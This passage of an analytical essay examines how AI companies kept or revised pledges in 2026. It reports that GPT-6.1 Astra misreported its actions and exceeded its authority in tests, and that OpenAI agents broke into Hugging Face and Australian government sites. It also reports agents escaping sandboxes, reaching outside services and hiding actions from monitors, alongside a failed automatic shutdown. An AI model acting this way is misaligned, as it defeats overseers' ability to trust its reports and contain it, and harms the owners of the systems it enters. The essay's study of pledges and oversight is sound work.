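The difference between a request and a formal order mattered to the companies. OpenAI never had to switch off a product already in use. Anthropic, however, had a formal order it could dispute, while a company that has agreed to a request has nothing to appeal. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that outsiders did not know what factors officials used to decide who could have the models. A licensing law would normally list those factors.

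The administration was itself moving away from the 2024 Republican platform's promise of lighter regulation for the industry. In May 2026, Trump pulled an earlier draft of the testing order because he feared that a longer review would block development. David Sacks, his former senior adviser on AI, publicly warned against departing from the original strategy. The National's report attributes the change to the models' growing power. The industry had no contract with the administration and no way to hold it to the platform.

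### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own initiative after the model misreported its actions and exceeded its authority in tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision on 28 September. The plan to launch in October was a weak pledge because it is not known to have been made to anyone in particular.

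On one reading, a release plan binds so little that OpenAI could drop this one as soon as it had a reason. D, the loss from breaking a promise to deliver in the worked example's formula, was close to zero because customers who wanted a strong model could still use the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The decision fits the view that a pledge's form determines its force, but it is a poor test of that view, because on any theory a plan that nobody relied on is easy to abandon. It is also slight evidence against the escalation view, since OpenAI dropped the plan even though it had spent money and months on the model and its staff presumably wanted to see it launched.

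The other reading is that launching had become unusually risky for OpenAI. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Shortly before the cancellation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, it suspended training of its most powerful models because one of them had exploited a flaw in the network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, asked a court for an injunction against developing new models without additional safeguards. The day after CBS News reported the cancellation, OpenAI apologised for its models entering four Australian government websites without permission. Australia had learned of a June breach only in September, through an email to a public mailbox.

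A new model that tended to exceed its authority might have done so again with customers. Suppose, in the worked example, that such incidents doubled the loss from an accident from 1,000 to 2,000. A company that had promised nothing would then release the model only if the risk of an accident were below 5%, instead of 10%. A company that would lose 150 by breaking a promise to deliver would release it only if the risk were below 12.5%, instead of 25%. In this example, the incidents offset most of the promise's effect on the decision.

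The two readings are compatible, since the first explains why cancelling had so few drawbacks and the second why launching might have had serious ones. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave only the test results as the reason for cancelling, and a different model reached the chatbot. By December OpenAI was supplying another model, Sol 6.2, whose number suggests it was released after 6.1. If so, the incidents and lawsuits had not stopped OpenAI from launching models that passed its tests, which is slight evidence that the test results decided the matter. A model with the same faults from before July 2026 would be a better comparison, but OpenAI has described no such case.

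### Cursor and SpaceX

OpenAI had a firmer obligation to Cursor, a coding tool that it had supplied with models for nearly four years. Their custom contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time if Cursor changed hands. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

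The new information was about the owner, SpaceX, which now also owned Twitter and xAI, Musk's AI company. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission was about distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A rival could use distillation to copy some of Astra's abilities.

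Cursor could do little about the notice. European rules on switching cloud suppliers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). The damage was limited, though. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI served 5% of the tool's customers, and developers could still use OpenAI's models there by paying OpenAI directly.

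On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it, and it had still not set a new cutoff date by the end of the month, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December, 96 days after withholding Astra, OpenAI announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would carry the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra.

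OpenAI announced its refusal in strong terms and then dropped it, which makes the refusal look like empty talk. However, the company said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, the subject of its complaint in August. Neither side published the terms, so outsiders can't check how much stronger the protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report, repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market flotation and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity, but notes that neither motive is confirmed.

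The exit clause is a simpler explanation of the sequence. OpenAI could cancel only for a limited time after the sale, so it had to decide before it could learn how the new owner would behave. Giving notice preserved its right to cancel while the two sides negotiated, and Truell said in August that they were already talking. The contract still affected OpenAI's conduct, since it followed the notice terms and kept supplying existing models to an owner it distrusted. The clause also gave OpenAI a lawful way to demand better terms, whereas British ministers had no such clause when they wanted to leave Concorde.

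### GPT-4o and "plenty of notice"

Ordinary ChatGPT users had no such contract. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner and complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Altman then wrote on X that if the company ever retired the model, it would give "plenty of notice".

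He named no number of days. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which was 15 days' notice. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still some hundreds of thousands of people. (OpenAI also had another reason to be rid of GPT-4o, since families were suing it over conversations that they said had encouraged suicide.)

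Some subscribers did not think 15 days was plenty of notice, but they could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the promise did not specify a number of days. Under the earlier formula, wording this vague makes the expected cost of breaking a promise very small. The promise may still have had some effect, since users got no notice in August 2025 and two weeks the second time. But the 2025 complaints would probably have led OpenAI to give notice even without Altman's promise.

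Cursor got 76 days' notice, about five times as long as subscribers got. The contract doesn't explain the whole difference, because a company that has built a product on a model needs more time to replace it than a person who can pick another from a menu. But the contract meant Cursor could have gone to court if OpenAI had cut it off early, whereas a subscriber could complain or cancel.

### Computing contracts and investors

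Sceptics often argue that AI companies can't afford to hold a model back because they have made much larger promises to suppliers and investors. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and has a $300 billion contract with Oracle, according to *OpenAI купит сотни тысяч видеокарт NVIDIA*, an article on the Russian-language technology site Megaobzor. IBTimes UK reported that by mid-2026 OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market flotation, and companies that seek investors usually tell them how fast they expect revenue to grow.

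Under the Microsoft commitment, OpenAI promised to buy computing capacity, not to release a particular model. The company must pay that bill whether or not it releases a new model, so the bill alone gives it no reason to release. The same is true of the 400 already spent on training in the worked example. The bill matters only if the company needs the new model's revenue to pay it. A developer that can pay from its existing products, or raise money from investors, does not need that revenue. It can also use the capacity to run older models or to train a safer successor.

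No published account of these decisions shows that OpenAI released a model because of a computing contract or a revenue promise. TechCrunch's guess about Cursor comes closest, but it is unconfirmed and concerns where OpenAI would sell a model it had already released. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against such a link, since OpenAI gave up that launch despite its commitments to suppliers.

OpenAI would have little reason to publish evidence of such pressure, so the lack of it is a weaker sign that there was no pressure than it seems. The pressure might also affect work before the final decision, for example by shortening the tests or making staff reluctant to report a bad result, as happened with the O-rings at NASA.

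### The cases compared

| Case | Promise and addressee | What the wording left open | New information | Decision | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI would take part in voluntary testing; US government | How many partners, who had the last word on them, how long the public would wait | Officials compared the model with Mythos 5 | Preview for about 20 approved companies, then a launch set for 9 July | Refusal risked a legal order; acceptance cost about two weeks |
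| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No promise to withdraw them | Not applicable | Export control order | Anthropic disabled both for all users | Defying the order would have meant breaking the law |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A plan to launch in October; no known addressee | Nearly everything | Bad test results, during a run of incidents | OpenAI cancelled the release | Lost sales; no known penalty |
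| Cursor, August to December 2026 | Supply contract; Cursor | OpenAI could cancel after a change of owner | SpaceX bought Cursor | Notice, an extension, then a new agreement | Little, as long as OpenAI gave notice in time |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | "Plenty of notice"; ChatGPT users | The number of days | Few people still used the model | OpenAI retired it after 15 days' notice | Complaints and cancelled subscriptions |
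| Computing contracts, from 2025 | Purchases of capacity; Microsoft and Oracle | Which models to release, and when | Bad test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled that model; no release traced to the contracts | Heavy only if OpenAI could not pay without the new model |

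## Safety pledges that became costly at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI is not known to have promised GPT-6.1 Astra to anyone, so it gave up little by shelving the model. A promise to hold a model back, or to let outsiders inspect it, can be much harder to keep, and a company usually makes it before knowing how hard it will be. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but two months later the company signed agreements that gave them much less.

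The man who led the change at Anthropic argues that the old pledge worsened the company's judgements. If he is right, companies can sometimes make better decisions by setting a pledge aside than by keeping it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had one. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy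 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's safety rules had an exit clause in a footnote, which the company widened over time. In 2023 it could loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The original clause would almost never have applied, while the later one would have applied as soon as one careless rival caught up, which was likely in a close race.

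Anthropic also changed a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and introduced ASL-3 safeguards, its policy listed thresholds beyond ASL-3 but left the safeguards for them to a future update. Anthropic's page of past policy versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up copy linked from that page showed it.

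The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that the policy constrained anything. Anthropic (2026) wrote that, to comply with its own standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without something like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal that the leadership supported gave the people responsible a way to insist on it. He is less sure that the effort was worth all the other work it displaced. Karnofsky is an insider, but he was arguing for dropping much of the old policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate what it had achieved.

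### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic released the third version on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compare it with its predecessors in detail, and the main changes are these:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No such promise |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments, two levels ahead | Anthropic commits to keep ASL-3; most stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
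| Competitors | Start strict, and loosen if rivals don't match | Start lower, and tighten if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| AI research ability | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of progress compressed into one |
| Plans | Later levels largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
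| Reporting | Reports on particular models or safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, including some models used only internally |

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with better ones, if it could do so at a similar cost. In the risk reports, it must explain why it went ahead with a model and how dangerous it thinks the model is. If that explanation relies partly on comparing the model with what rivals have already released, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

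Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. American politics had turned against regulation, so the thresholds had not prompted the government action Anthropic had hoped for. And Anthropic could not meet the highest levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it complied easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

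### The case that the old promise distorted judgement

Karnofsky's argument starts from the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need at the next levels, which would have had to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

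He also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little. Some companies not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity, and governments would probably not have followed because of what he calls a grey zone, where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic brought in ASL-3 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models gave little help to weapon makers. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they gave a lot of help. He expects that a company that stopped work during such a period would look alarmist.

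Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would therefore have hurt Anthropic severely and, in Karnofsky's view, barely helped the public. He reports enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it. The loan officers who refused to downgrade their borrowers had the same problem.

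A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strict promises can produce lenient ratings. Let r be the probability, on the company's evidence, that a model has crossed a threshold. Declaring it costs the company F, because expensive safeguards or a pause must follow. Keeping quiet costs it M if the model really has crossed and somebody later proves it. The company declares when

r × M > F,

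or in other words when r is above F / M. If M is 100 and the safeguards cost 10, it declares at any probability above 10%. If they cost 90, it waits until it is 90% sure. If they cost more than 100, it never declares, however good the evidence is.

Suppose also that safeguards protect the public in proportion to their cost, and that r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. The company then declares a share 1 − F / M of its models, and the average protection is F × (1 − F / M).

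| Cost of declaring (F) | Declares above, if M is 100 | Average protection | Declares above, if M is 200 | Average protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 5% | 9.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 45% | 49.5 |

With M at 100, the strictest promise protects the public no better than the mildest, because the company so seldom admits that the promise applies. This is close to Karnofsky's conclusion that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The right-hand columns show that if outsiders are twice as likely to catch a missed threshold, M doubles and the strictest promise becomes the most protective of the three. A company whose pledge distorts its ratings can therefore either weaken the pledge or let outsiders check the ratings.

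OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 shows that a company will sometimes make a finding about its own model even when that finding is expensive. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "critical" threshold for cyber operations, at which it had pledged in its Preparedness Framework to stop development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the added monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by 20%.

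The finding delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. The finding also came weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when denying the model's abilities would have been unusually risky, so M in the calculation was high. Anthropic came under pressure at a quieter time.

### The case against revising the promise

Critics of version 3.0 argue that people relied on the old promise. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold it to account. Others wrote that people had chosen jobs because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, and that policy advocates, himself included, had discussed exit clauses from the start. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says that getting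 a company to stop on its own was never a main goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy.

Both accounts can be accurate, because Anthropic's staff and its policy advisers were describing the same document to different people. Anyone who read only the main text would have seen a promise to pause but not the exit clause, which was in a footnote. In the first version, that clause applied only in a near-apocalyptic emergency, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably have thought that competition alone would not release Anthropic from its promise.

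Their second objection is that a promise offers no assurance if its maker can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. On this view, Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea at the time, because otherwise they would have changed the policy. Karnofsky answers that the company could hardly revise the policy at will, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year. That is evidence of resistance inside Anthropic, but it is less reassuring to outsiders, who could not see that resistance and learned of the new version when it appeared.

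Critics also doubt that honest ratings are worth much if they have no consequences. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a report that its model is dangerous and carry on. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet the roadmap's goals, though he calls this an open question.

Williams and Freund's analysis gives each side some support. They began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but invoke the exit clause, which would reward it for arguing that its model added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think an honest policy is better than one the company would not follow.

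The second option's bad incentive remains, however. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the danger that rivals have created. Version 3.0 adds a requirement that the board and the trust approve a report that makes this argument, but both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

Williams and Freund conclude that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that releasing a model in breach of a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning because it would have cost Anthropic so much. Few people will react as strongly to a paragraph in a risk report. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was binding. Their concern is limited because they never thought a pause was likely and because the pledge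 had an exit clause.

This last point is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's argument. If Anthropic would never have paused, its staff had little reason to fear that a declaration would trigger a pause, and their ratings should not have suffered. Both claims can be true only if openly breaking the pledge would also have been painful. The loss from declaring, F, is then the smaller of the loss from pausing and the loss from publicly refusing to pause. The pledge was strong enough to make a declaration unpleasant, but perhaps too weak to make Anthropic stop. This also helps to explain the timing of the revision. Karnofsky thought that a revision at the last possible moment would send a much worse signal than an early one, so revising early did Anthropic less harm. Because Anthropic revised the pledge early, nobody will learn what it would have done if a model had crossed the line.

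Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or board approval for any release above a certain capability level. They note that the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. The company must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high threshold, and if it has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic said that no well-established organisations existed to do this work more widely, and that it was running trials. Within seven months it promised to give outsiders much broader access.

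### Evaluators with employee-level access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its models, data and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared OpenAI's pledge with the agreements it signed with four organisations on 16 November.

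| | Task | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's pledge | Evaluation by outsiders | No end date | Access at employee level |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Tied to one run; a second assessment not yet agreed | Narrower than METR had proposed |
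| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | A pilot | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the most fully described. Its researchers can examine code, training data and saved intermediate versions of models, but OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The researchers can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. They also have no access to Slack, which OpenAI staff use to message one another.

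Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. These protections are useful, although readers would still have to trust Apollo on any point where OpenAI removed the evidence.

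METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and design its own tests, but only for the one training run. It had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. The closest is Transluce's planned second assessment, which would look at how test results influence release decisions.

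OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, promises longer engagements later, and describes the access as "deep", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It linked them to the White House Accord but, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI also argued that it had to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody had yet agreed on standards for such work. On the day of the announcement, Altman said that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

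Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack called the agreements a retreat, arguing that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside safety collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already promised continuing, employee-like access, and wrote that nobody had a good answer. Losing their jobs may have led the researchers to judge OpenAI harshly, but the terms are public and support their main claim.

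"Employee-level access" is much more specific than Altman's earlier promise of "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o. A reader can compare what an employee can see with what Apollo can see and find a gap. But the pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI can still say that full access is coming. If the pledge had included a deadline such as "by the end of November", nobody could now claim that the November terms were only the first stage.

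#### What the pledge may have changed

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version of what Altman promised. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke with some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose anything it removed.

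| | July pilot | November agreements | Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Two people, three weeks | Four organisations, weeks to months | Continuing |
| Staff they can question | Some technical staff | Approved staff | Any colleague |
| What readers learn about redactions | Nothing independently | Apollo can explain their effect | Not specified |

The November terms are a clear improvement on July's but fall well short of Altman's September pledge. The shortfall alone doesn't show that the pledge had no effect. But the improvement might have come without it, since METR and Redwood already expected more openness in future reviews and OpenAI had signed the Accord in the meantime.

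Giving evaluators access came to carry risks that Altman could have foreseen. Companies fear that an evaluator who works inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to a rival. An evaluator who reads internal messages may also find evidence that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. These concerns justify some limits, such as requiring evaluators to use company laptops. They do not explain why nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules, since that could be done without publishing technical secrets.

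The choice of assessors raises a further doubt about independence. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The calculation above requires someone outside the company who can prove that it has missed something, and the other three agreements come closer to providing that.

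### When OpenAI could resume training

OpenAI made a second promise of restraint in September, this time with an explicit condition. After one of its most capable models reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of those models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported.

Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI disclosed this 22 days later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. They escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI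 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that it repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

Outsiders can confirm parts of this. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers published a record of it after OpenAI reported it to them. This is good evidence that the tests were real and found something serious, but it doesn't show whether the repairs are enough to contain the next model. OpenAI judged that they were, and Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) points out that this judgement is the company's own. OpenAI also admitted that future models might find other gaps.

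Outsiders could not test whether OpenAI had met the condition, because it depended only on OpenAI's own confidence. OpenAI could have resumed training after two days or two months and made the same claim. Its main finding was that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort. The nonprofits METR and Redwood had found in the summer that agents could keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says that it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

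A rule that OpenAI announced in August was easier to check because it set a time limit and OpenAI published the times of a later incident. If a monitor raised a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September the monitor flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after that, because an automatic shutdown had failed and caused confusion. The rule seems to have covered that run, in which case OpenAI exceeded the limit by about two hours.

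OpenAI could have set a condition for resuming in the same way, as the Dutch government did with its count of SS-20s. It could have promised that METR or Redwood would first repeat their summer attacks on the repaired system and publish whether any still worked. Listing particular repairs would have been a mistake, since the tests found flaws that nobody knew about in September. OpenAI could also have promised to announce the restart on the day it happened. Either promise might have made the pause longer than 11 days, and OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to wait for the result.

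## What governments and courts do when an AI company keeps or breaks its word

OpenAI alone decided whether it had met its condition for resuming training in October 2026, so nobody else could penalise it for restarting too soon. Outsiders can enforce other pledges. A customer can cancel a contract, an attorney general can sue over a misleading statement, and a law can impose fines on a company that breaks its own policy. Governments can also penalise a company for keeping its word, and the heaviest penalty of 2026 fell on a company that refused to break its word.

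### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history, most of which is undisputed. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work allowed some things that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

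Formally, this was the customer's promise, because the contractors that supplied Claude to the department had agreed to the policy. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used the model. Anthropic's own part was to keep the two exclusions if the customer asked to remove them.

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms, and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for buying AI services.

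Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later said that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

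Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

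#### What each side said the contract had promised

Anthropic argued that the two exclusions had been in the terms from the start and that the department had accepted them. While the exclusions were in force, the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

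The department thought that only the law, and not a supplier's terms, should limit military use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He complained that Anthropic wanted terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic had suggested that the department could phone to ask for an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic had offered this as flexibility, but Michael thought it meant the department would have to consult a supplier in the middle of an operation.

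Michael also accused Anthropic of questioning an operation that its existing terms plainly allowed. An executive had made a remark to another department supplier, but Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. So the department treated the contract partly as a promise to supply a working model for everything the terms permitted, without argument.

#### Did the pledge make Anthropic refuse?

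When the department asked, Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions in its policy. Writing a limit into the policy was therefore not enough to make the company defend it. Amodei refused to drop the other two because he thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. So he might have refused both uses even if Anthropic had never mentioned them.

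By February, though, backing down would have been embarrassing for either man. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against these uses in a January essay and had discussed them in a newspaper interview. Hegseth had announced a rule for all suppliers, so an exception for Anthropic would have been easy to notice. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The contract wording was apparently easier to reconcile than the public positions, which fits Fearon's model of a dispute in which backing down becomes more damaging for both sides.

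Hegseth's threat also acted like the penalty in the worked example for breaking a promise to deliver. Anthropic had never promised anyone the two uses, but a customer as powerful as the Pentagon could create the penalty by itself. Because of the threat, refusing endangered Anthropic's business with every company that sells to the military, in addition to the contract it would have lost anyway.

#### Two statutes, two courts

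Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
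| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the designation | 8 April: the judges left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In March, Lin wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with the government (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). The administration appealed her injunction (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims, holding that the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no hearing beforehand and misused the statute. Axios expected a further appeal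 (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

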